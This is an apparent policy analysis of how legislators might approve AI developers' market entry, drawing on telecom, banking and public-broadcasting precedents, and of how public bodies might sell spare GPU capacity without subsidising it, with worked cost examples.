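Section 271 would be difficult to copy for AI because developers already sell applications, so permission to sell them would not be a reward. A legislature could instead let developers continue only while they met a checklist, which might require them to give notice before cutting off access and to provide equal access to new models. The legislature should probably let the regulator update the checklist as the technology changes.

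### What banks may do

The U.S. Code's *Interests in nonbanking organizations* generally bars companies that own banks from owning other kinds of business. One exception lets them engage in activities that the Federal Reserve considers closely related to banking. In *National Courier Association v. Board of Governors* (1975), the D.C. Circuit said the Federal Reserve could consider whether banks already provided the service or a very similar one. The Federal Reserve also weighs public benefits, such as more competition, against harms, such as conflicts of interest.

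This test let banks into some technology markets. In 1984 the D.C. Circuit upheld the Federal Reserve's decision to let Citicorp sell data processing, over the objections of a trade association of data-processing companies. An AI regulator that used a similar test would have to decide what is "closely related" to training a model. Running a chatbot surely is, but running a travel agency that uses the chatbot to book flights probably isn't.

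Since 1999, well-run banking groups have been able to start activities on a list of approved financial services and notify the Federal Reserve afterwards. For other non-bank activities, companies usually have to give notice in advance, and can generally proceed if the Federal Reserve doesn't object. An AI regulator could similarly approve coding tools for every developer that met certain conditions, which would be much quicker than approving each product.

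According to PolicyRisk's *Title 12, Banks and Banking*, when a banking group applies to buy another bank, the law treats the application as approved if the Federal Reserve doesn't act within 91 days of receiving the complete record. A regulator that needs more time can therefore ask for more documents before it calls the record complete.

Existing sellers can also stop an approval by persuading the legislature to overrule the approving body. In 2001 the Federal Reserve and the Treasury proposed to let large banking groups act as estate agents. Estate agents lobbied against the idea, and Congress blocked it year by year before making the prohibition permanent in 2009. An independent regulator would give AI start-ups only limited protection from this kind of lobbying.

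### Public broadcasters online

The closest model for approving a public AI service comes from public broadcasting, where publicly funded free services compete with private ones. From 2007 to 2017, the BBC's governing body, the BBC Trust, applied a public value test to major new services. The Trust assessed the value to the public, and the media regulator Ofcom assessed the effect on competitors. The process normally took up to six months.

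The Trust approved the BBC's video service, iPlayer, in April 2007, but cut the time that viewers could keep downloaded programmes from a proposed 13 weeks to 30 days. In 2009 it refused a £68 million plan to add local video news to the BBC's websites, because it feared the plan would harm local newspapers. Many local newspapers kept shrinking anyway, though the refusal may have slowed their decline.

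Officials find it hard to predict who will dominate a new market. In 2009 Britain's Competition Commission, which reviewed mergers, blocked Project Kangaroo, an online video service planned by ITV, Channel 4 and the BBC's commercial arm. It feared that the three would face too little competition. Netflix launched in Britain three years later. If a regulator had been asked in 2023 whether OpenAI would dominate chatbots, it could easily have made the same mistake.

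Since 2009, online services from German public broadcasters have had to pass a three-step test. Each broadcaster's supervisory council asks whether a service meets a social need, how it contributes to competition in journalism and what it will cost. The councils approved nearly all existing services, which is unsurprising because they belong to the broadcasters they judge. But the same reform limited how long broadcasters could keep material online, and ZDF, a national broadcaster, deleted about 80 percent of its web content. In Britain, the regulator Ofcom took over the final decision on BBC services from the BBC's governing body in 2017.

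| Exception | Who approves | Main test | Who must prove it | If the approver is silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell companies in long distance | FCC | 14-item checklist and the public interest | The company | It stays out |
| New activities for bank owners | Federal Reserve | Close relation to banking, with benefits above harms | The company, except for listed activities | It can generally proceed |
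| New BBC services, 2007 to 2017 | BBC Trust | Public value above harm to the market | BBC managers | The service can't start |
| German broadcasters online | Their own councils | Social need, contribution to journalism, cost | The broadcaster | The service can't start |

A city might need to replace the model in its AI assistant before a six-month test of the old one is finished. The approver should therefore judge the assistant's purpose, budget and likely effect on private sellers, and let the city change models without applying again. A free assistant for parking permits would probably be easier to approve than a general chatbot.

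### A charter from Congress

Under Jayapal's framework, Congress would decide whether to charter each AI company worth $1 billion or more. A new National AI Charter Authority would decide for smaller companies, and all charters would need reapproval every ten years, as Broadband Breakfast reports. Executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. The Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal calls the charter's conditions "a mandatory price of entry into the AI industry".

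Jayapal takes national bank charters as her model. The Comptroller of the Currency, a Treasury official, has issued these since the 1860s without needing a vote in Congress. Congress did vote on the charters of the two early Banks of the United States, and both ended for political reasons. Congress narrowly refused to renew the first in 1811, and President Andrew Jackson vetoed a renewal of the second in 1832. New York's legislature also once granted bank charters one at a time, and politicians used them to reward their allies. In 1838 the state opened banking to anyone who met fixed conditions.

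Approval by Congress would probably require an ordinary law for each charter. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a bill through both chambers and presenting it to the president. A president could therefore veto one developer's charter and sign a competitor's.

If 300 companies were worth $1 billion or more, the first round of approvals would need about as many laws as Congress usually passes in two years, and renewals would add an average of 30 a year. Congress could approve many companies in one bill, but then it would hardly be examining them. A company would be refused if Congress didn't act, so a committee chair could keep it out of business by never scheduling a vote, unless the final bill let existing companies operate while they waited.

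The $1 billion threshold would also distort investment. A start-up valued at $900 million would have a strong reason to avoid raising money at a higher valuation, particularly if it had opponents in Congress.

A refusal would be far more drastic than one under section 271. A Bell company refused by the FCC kept its local telephone business, but if Congress refused OpenAI, ChatGPT would have to close in the United States. Legislators would hesitate to do that, and OpenAI would know it. Schwartz argued that companies meet conditions only when they believe the approver will hold firm, so a penalty too severe to use may be less effective than a smaller one.

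The framework already provides for a charter authority that could do most of this work. Congress could set the test in law and let the authority apply it to companies of every size, with a deadline for decisions, written reasons and a right of appeal.

### OpenAI's approved customers

In the summer of 2026, the American government decided who could use a new OpenAI model, which shows how approval works when nobody publishes the rules. The government restricted the release for security reasons, not to decide whether OpenAI could enter a market. The restriction covered OpenAI's API as well as Codex, its own coding tool, so a developer that sold only wholesale would have faced it too.

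On 2 June President Trump signed an order inviting developers to give the government early access to powerful models. Fortune (2026) reports that this access would be voluntary and last up to 30 days before wider release. The order stated that it didn't authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied the export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

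Two White House offices then asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of customers. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the government's first such request before a launch. OpenAI released the model to about 20 partners on 26 June. In a memo quoted by Quartz (2026), Altman told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI agreed, but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that the arrangement shouldn't become "the long-term default". The government allowed a broad launch on 8 July.

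Nobody outside the government knew what a customer or a model had to do to win approval. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, an essay by a former member of Trump's White House staff, argues that the officials didn't know either. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says the administration reportedly finished its framework for future models in early August but kept it secret. The think tank, which often opposes Trump, warns that a president could use such a system to give his own party better AI than its opponents before an election. It offers no evidence that this happened, but secret criteria would make such favoritism very hard to detect. The FCC, by contrast, had to explain its decisions on the Bell companies, and AT&T challenged the New York approval in court, though it lost.

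The government had a serious reason to act, because the newest models could find and exploit software flaws. The delay was also short. Hyperdimensional's essay points out that developers recover much of a model's cost in its first few months on sale. If that period lasts 16 weeks, the 12 days of restricted access took up about 11 percent of it.

Even a short restriction can affect competition between application makers, since the approved partners could start building with GPT-5.6 while their rivals waited. A neutrality rule would forbid OpenAI to favour some customers in this way on its own initiative, but might not apply when the government chooses the customers. Publishing the criteria and letting any company that meets them join the preview would reduce the problem.

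## The exception for spare capacity

The argument for letting a barred public body or AI developer sell its spare computing time is that the time would otherwise be wasted. A GPU loses most of its value within a few years whether or not anyone uses it, so selling its idle hours gives customers cheap computing and returns money to whoever paid for the GPU.

Opponents worry that the seller will undercut companies that have to recover all their costs. They also fear that it will buy too much equipment in order to have a surplus, or neglect the work the equipment was meant for.

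### Is $1.50 an hour a fair price?

Suppose a state university runs 10,000 GPUs for its researchers. The chips, buildings and staff cost $200 million a year regardless of use, and each GPU-hour used adds $0.30, mostly for electricity. The university has 87.6 million GPU-hours available a year. If the researchers used every GPU-hour, each would cost $2.58, of which $2.28 is a share of the $200 million. Accountants call the $2.58 the fully distributed cost and the $0.30 the incremental cost.

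The researchers need every GPU before major deadlines, but they use only 70 percent of the available GPU hours over the year. The university sells the other 26.3 million hours to companies at $1.50 each. It earns $39.4 million and spends $7.9 million on electricity, so the sales reduce the cost to taxpayers by $31.5 million.

In 1975 the economist Gerald Faulhaber set out two tests for whether one group of customers subsidises another. Let C(R) be the cost of serving only the researchers, C(S) the cost of serving only the outside companies, and C(R + S) the cost of serving both. The companies' total payment P involves no subsidy in either direction if

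C(R + S) − C(R) ≤ P ≤ C(S)

The left side is the incremental cost of serving the companies. If they pay less than that, taxpayers are subsidizing them. The right side is their stand-alone cost, or what they would pay for a cluster of their own. If they pay more than that, they are subsidizing the researchers.

Serving the researchers alone costs $218.4 million and serving everyone costs $226.3 million, so the companies have to pay at least the $7.9 million difference, or $0.30 an hour. A separate cluster of 3,000 GPUs could supply the same number of hours for $67.9 million, or $2.58 an hour, if small clusters cost as much per GPU as large ones. A price of $1.50 an hour passes both tests because it lies between these two hourly figures.

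Now suppose the researchers never need more than 7,000 GPUs, and the university bought the other 3,000 to sell time on them. Serving the researchers alone would cost $158.4 million, so the incremental cost of the sales is $67.9 million. At $1.50 an hour, the companies still pay $39.4 million, so taxpayers lose $28.5 million a year.

| Price per GPU-hour | Yearly effect on taxpayers if the hours are left over | Yearly effect if the university bought 3,000 GPUs to sell |
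|---|---|---|
| $0.30 | No gain or loss | Loss of $60 million |
| $1.50 | Gain of $31.5 million | Loss of $28.5 million |
| $2.58 | Gain of $60 million | No gain or loss |

The cluster, the customers and the university's accounts are the same in both cases. Only the reason for buying the last 3,000 GPUs differs, so an auditor can't tell from the accounts alone whether $1.50 is a subsidised price.

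The calculation slightly overstates the savings from removing the extra GPUs if they share buildings and staff with the rest. But a price of $1.50 would pass only if removing all 3,000 saved less than $31.5 million a year, about half of their proportional share of the fixed costs.

Competitors may still think a price that passes the tests is unfair. A company that has to build a new cluster can't match $1.50 for long if its full cost is $2.58, but one with idle GPUs can, because its incremental cost is also about $0.30. Large cloud companies already sell time this way. Amazon offers discounts of up to 90 percent on unused capacity, which it can take back with two minutes' notice. A law that barred public bodies from pricing below full cost would therefore hold them to a stricter standard than their largest private competitors.

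The incentive to overbuild depends on who keeps the profit from sales. If the legislature pays the fixed costs and the cluster's manager keeps the profit, each extra GPU brings the manager about $10,500 a year and costs taxpayers $20,000. The manager also earns $1.20 on each hour sold to a company and nothing on an hour given to a researcher, and so has a reason to conclude that researchers need less time than they request.

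### How regulators treated spare computers

Telephone companies faced a similar choice in the 1960s. They needed large computers to handle calls at busy times, but the computers were partly idle for the rest of the day. The Second Circuit's *GTE Service Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (1973) describes how telephone companies came to sell data processing because of this spare capacity. Other large institutions had gone further and bought bigger computers than they needed to sell the excess capacity.

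Computer pricing encouraged companies to buy more capacity than they needed. A computer's capacity rose with the square of its price, as the Second Circuit noted, so a machine twice as powerful cost only about 41 percent more. A company could in good faith buy the machine with the lowest price per calculation and end up with a surplus. Buyers of GPU clusters have much less of this excuse, because they can add chips in small groups at a roughly constant price.

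The FCC banned the sales altogether in Computer I. No telephone company could "sell, lease or otherwise make available to any other entity any capacity" on computers it used for communications. The commission added this rule after publishing a draft for comment in 1970. The telephone companies objected that the FCC had found only possible abuses. They also disagreed about whether the ban covered computers used purely for internal work such as billing.

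The Second Circuit upheld the ban because it prevented telephone companies from diverting equipment from telephone service. It struck down two other rules, which barred a telephone company from buying data processing from its own subsidiary and barred the subsidiary from using the company's name. The FCC had adopted those rules to protect competition in data processing, a market it had chosen not to regulate. The risk that companies would neglect telephone service was therefore enough to justify the ban, but the risk that they would undercut data processing rivals would not have been.

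Bank regulators were more lenient. The Federal Reserve Board interprets its rules on bank owners as letting their data-processing businesses sell excess capacity for any kind of data. These businesses may not buy equipment "solely for the purpose of creating excess capacity", and they may not supply hardware with the capacity or any software beyond what is needed to run the system. The seller should also keep separate accounts and show them to customers who ask for financial information, presumably so that it can't use the bank's financial strength to attract business.

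The word "solely" makes the test easy to pass. If the university ordered all 10,000 GPUs together and its researchers used most of them, it could say that it didn't buy the equipment solely to create a surplus. It would probably fail if the only difference were that it ordered the last 3,000 separately.

National banks have a more carefully worded rule from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (2014). They may sell electronic capacity that they "legitimately acquired or developed" for banking, and the rule gives four examples of how a legitimate surplus can arise:

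- the most practical equipment on the market is larger than the bank needs
- the bank reasonably expects to need more capacity during the equipment's life
- demand has peaks, so the equipment is idle at other times
- the bank's business shrinks or becomes more efficient after the purchase

This list is useful because it covers the reasons for the purchase, which the accounts alone don't show. Seasonal deadlines would justify the university's surplus, but a plan to sell computing time to companies would not. Expected growth is a weaker justification, since chips bought for researchers arriving in four years will be nearly obsolete by then.

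The Comptroller's rule sets no minimum price and no limit on how much spare capacity a bank can sell. It also covers some services that seem remote from banking, including internet access and long-distance communications.

Under German local government law, a city may generally run a business only if it serves a public purpose, and in many states only if private companies couldn't do the job equally well. Ringwald, Schneider and Cagan (2019) explain in *Smart Cities gestalten* that a city may still carry on a side activity that fails these tests if the activity is connected with the city's main task, merely supplements it and serves the main operation. The activity must also require no new capacity and must not interfere with the main work. German lawyers also use the term *Randnutzung*, or use at the margin, for cases such as selling advertising space on city trams.

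The ban on new capacity deals with overbuilding much more directly than the word "solely" does. Ringwald and colleagues apply it to a city's data platform, which may count as a side activity if it uses existing resources but probably doesn't if the city expands substantially to run it. They expect electric-scooter rental by a city utility to fail this test, because the utility would have to buy scooters. The university's 3,000 extra GPUs would fail for the same reason. The ban is harder to apply when the old cluster wears out. If the university then needs only 7,000 GPUs but replaces all 10,000, it has not added capacity, but it has still bought 3,000 GPUs in order to sell their capacity.

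The US Energy Department lets its laboratories work for outside customers through its Strategic Partnership Projects programme. The work must not harm the laboratory's own programmes, compete directly with private companies or burden the department's resources in future. Customers normally pay the full cost. On the department's supercomputers, researchers who publish their results generally pay nothing, while companies that keep their results secret pay the full cost.

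Full-cost pricing protects rivals and taxpayers but can leave machines idle. When researchers use 70 percent of the hours, the university's average cost is $3.56 an hour. If it charges that much and companies can rent elsewhere for $2.50, they won't buy from it. If researchers then use the cluster less, the average cost rises, and the full-cost price rises with it.

| Rule applied to the university | Selling leftover hours at $1.50 | Selling time on 3,000 GPUs bought for the purpose |
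|---|---|---|
| FCC, 1971 | Illegal | Illegal |
| Federal Reserve interpretation | Legal with separate accounts | Possibly legal if researchers share the equipment |
| Comptroller of the Currency | Legal | Probably illegal |
| German side-activity rule | Legal if connected with the university's work | Illegal |
| Energy Department | Illegal unless the price covers full cost | Illegal if it competes with private companies |

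### Commercial use of public AI computers

The European Union has the clearest numerical limit on selling time on public supercomputers, which it buys with member states through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking. Under the Undertaking's 2021 regulation, the EU charges commercial users market prices by the hour and limits commercial use to 20 percent of its own access time on each machine. Public-sector users and companies doing certain publicly funded research pay nothing, and small companies can also get free time for their own innovation projects.

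The EU's share of a leading machine can't exceed half, so commercial users can buy at most a tenth of the machine through this route. If the university's cluster were such a machine, that tenth would be 8.8 million GPU-hours a year, or 1,000 GPUs running continuously. The countries that host the machines control the remaining access time.

The 20 percent limit is a quota, not strictly a spare-capacity rule. It applies whether or not the hours would otherwise be idle, so EuroHPC could sell time while scientists were waiting for it. But a fixed quota is easy to check, and requiring market prices reduces the risk that EuroHPC will undercut private clouds. The fees go towards its operating costs.

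The EU widened access in 2024 by creating AI factories, which combine supercomputers with help for people developing AI. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (2024) lists start-ups, other companies, universities and public bodies among the intended users. A start-up that trains a model there free of charge may later sell it in competition with a company that paid for its own computing, so free access can distort competition more than selling access commercially would.

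In January 2026 the EU took a different approach to AI gigafactories, much larger sites meant for developing and running the most advanced models. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) lets the EU pay up to 17 percent of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and participating countries must at least match its contribution. The EU and those countries each get access time in proportion to what they paid. A consortium, which can include private companies, pays for the rest of the equipment and all the operating costs.

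If the EU and a host country each paid 17 percent, they would control 34 percent of the computing time and the consortium would control the rest. The consortium's sales would then be the site's main business and would not need a spare-capacity exception. The consortium could even end up subsidizing the public users. On the university's figures, the public share would be 29.8 million hours, and the consortium would spend about $8.9 million a year on electricity for users who might pay nothing.

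The gigafactory regulation contains a kind of spare-capacity rule between governments. Member states can give EuroHPC available access time that they haven't committed to anyone, mainly for start-ups and small companies to use in research and innovation. The Council of the European Union defines spare time by existing commitments, which are much easier to check than idle chips. A country could still commit time generously to its own favourites and report that nothing was left.

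American public AI computers mostly allocate time by eligibility. The National AI Research Resource pilot is for researchers and teachers, and small companies have generally needed a federal research grant to qualify. Empire AI in New York serves researchers at its member universities and institutes. California's CalCompute is still being planned, and SB 53, the 2025 law behind it, gives a consortium until 1 January 2027 to report on how it should work. All three programmes exist for research in the public interest, and selling leftover hours to companies would depart from that purpose.

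### Whether an AI chip is ever spare

Training can use almost any amount of computing. A researcher with an idle GPU can test another version of a model or repeat an experiment, so a university could truthfully say that it has no spare hours. A sale would then cost $0.30 plus the value of the research it displaced.

But when computing is free, people ask for hours that they wouldn't pay even $0.30 to use, so a long queue doesn't prove that this research is valuable. The university could instead give each project a budget to spend on GPU time at $0.30 an hour or on other research expenses. Any hour that no researcher wanted at that price would be spare. This definition favours researchers, since it lets them keep an hour they value at $0.40 even if a company would pay $1.50 for it.

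GPUs also sit idle for technical reasons. A large training run needs thousands of connected GPUs at once, so some of them wait while smaller jobs finish on the others. If 5,000 GPUs wait for an average of four hours before a run starts, 20,000 GPU-hours become available in short pieces. A customer summarising old documents can use these hours, but someone running a live chatbot can't, because its users expect an answer whenever they ask.

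An exception limited to capacity that is really spare would cover few of the AI services that people most often argue about. If a city promised its residents an assistant at all hours, it would have to reserve computing capacity for it, and reserved capacity isn't spare. A city that rents a model and pays by the token has no spare capacity, because it can buy less.

AI developers also have quiet periods, and OpenAI and Anthropic offer half-price processing to customers who can wait up to a day for results. But developers can also use spare chips for their own training. A developer that rents chips to another company has decided that the rent is worth more than using them itself, but the chips wouldn't necessarily have been idle otherwise.

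SpaceX's contract to rent computers to Anthropic, for example, is reportedly worth $15 billion a year, which makes it a business in its own right. Altman wrote in November 2025 that OpenAI was also looking at ways to sell computing capacity directly. Even Amazon's cloud wasn't a way to use computers left idle after Christmas, according to its chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, although people often describe it as one. He said that customers would have used up Amazon's surplus within two months of the launch.

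Developers need the exception only under some restrictions. A wholesale-only rule already lets them sell to other companies, but Ramzanali's cloud bill might force a developer to sell its AI business if it sublet part of a half-empty data centre. An exception for short, interruptible rentals would prevent that without covering SpaceX's contract with Anthropic.

A loosely worded exception for spare capacity could defeat an outright ban on running AI services. OpenAI could say that it had bought all its chips for training and that ChatGPT only used those it didn't need at the moment. To prevent this, legislators could follow the Federal Reserve's limit on software and let a developer rent out computers with only the software needed to operate them. Customers would have to bring their own models, so the developer could avoid wasting capacity without running a chatbot.

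### Conditions for a workable clause

A clause for public bodies could combine five conditions:

1. An hour is spare only if no eligible user would take it at its incremental cost. Each month the operator publishes how many hours eligible users requested, received and were refused.
2. Eligible users come first. The operator can interrupt an outside customer's work within an hour when one of them needs the machine.
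3. The operator auctions spare hours and accepts no bid below incremental cost plus a fixed contribution to common costs.
4. Outside customers may use no more than 20 percent of the machine's hours in a year.
5. Permission ends after two years, or earlier if the operator buys more capacity. To renew it, an independent auditor has to find that the operator would have bought a machine of the same size without the sales.

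The gigafactory regulation offers models for parts of this. The Council of the European Union requires each site to set aside computing time for EU-funded research, give that research priority in scheduling, and submit an annual audit report and data on how people used the EU's computing time.

American postal law is one model for setting the contribution. The US Postal Service has a monopoly on letters but competes with private companies to deliver parcels. Its competitive services have to cover their own costs and an appropriate share of the costs they have in common with letters. For about a decade, regulators set the minimum share at 5.5 percent. For the university, 5.5 percent of $200 million is $11 million, or $0.42 per spare hour, so the lowest acceptable bid would be $0.72.

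If companies were willing to pay $1.50, bidding would usually push the price above that minimum. The minimum would mainly stop officials from giving hours away to companies they favor. A minimum of $2.58 would protect competitors better, but if nobody would pay that much for interruptible time, the university would lose all of the $31.5 million it could have earned.

The 20 percent cap would also cost the university about $10.5 million a year at a price of $1.50 an hour, because it could sell only 17.5 million of its 26.3 million spare hours. In return, the cap limits taxpayers' losses if the auditor misses overbuilding. A university that needed 7,000 GPUs could sell time on at most 1,750 extra ones, so taxpayers would lose about $16.6 million a year instead of $28.5 million.

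Caps tend to rise once an industry depends on the sales they limit. Regulators long allowed the data-processing businesses of bank holding companies to earn up to 30 percent of their data-processing revenue from non-financial work. The Federal Reserve Board's *Bank Holding Companies and Change in Bank Control* (2003) raised the limit to 49 percent. This meant a business with $70 million in financial work could earn about $67 million from other work, up from $30 million. Banks argued that the two kinds of processing used the same equipment and skills, and that hospitals wanted one supplier for both billing and medical records. All 13 comments on the proposal came from the financial industry and supported loosening the rules. There were no comments from data-processing companies, which had fought Citicorp over the same market two decades earlier.

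An expiry date helps limit this drift because the operator must justify the sales again every two years. It would also discourage customers from building a business on university computers that they might lose. Some customers would pay less, but one who needs a dependable long-term supply should rent from a company that built capacity for that purpose.

The legislature also has to decide who keeps the revenue. If the university keeps all of it, the manager has a reason to overbuild and to turn researchers away. If the treasury takes all of it, the manager has no reason to sell anything and the spare GPUs stay idle. Letting the university keep a quarter would give the manager about $0.30 an hour for organising the sales and leave much less to gain from buying an unnecessary GPU.
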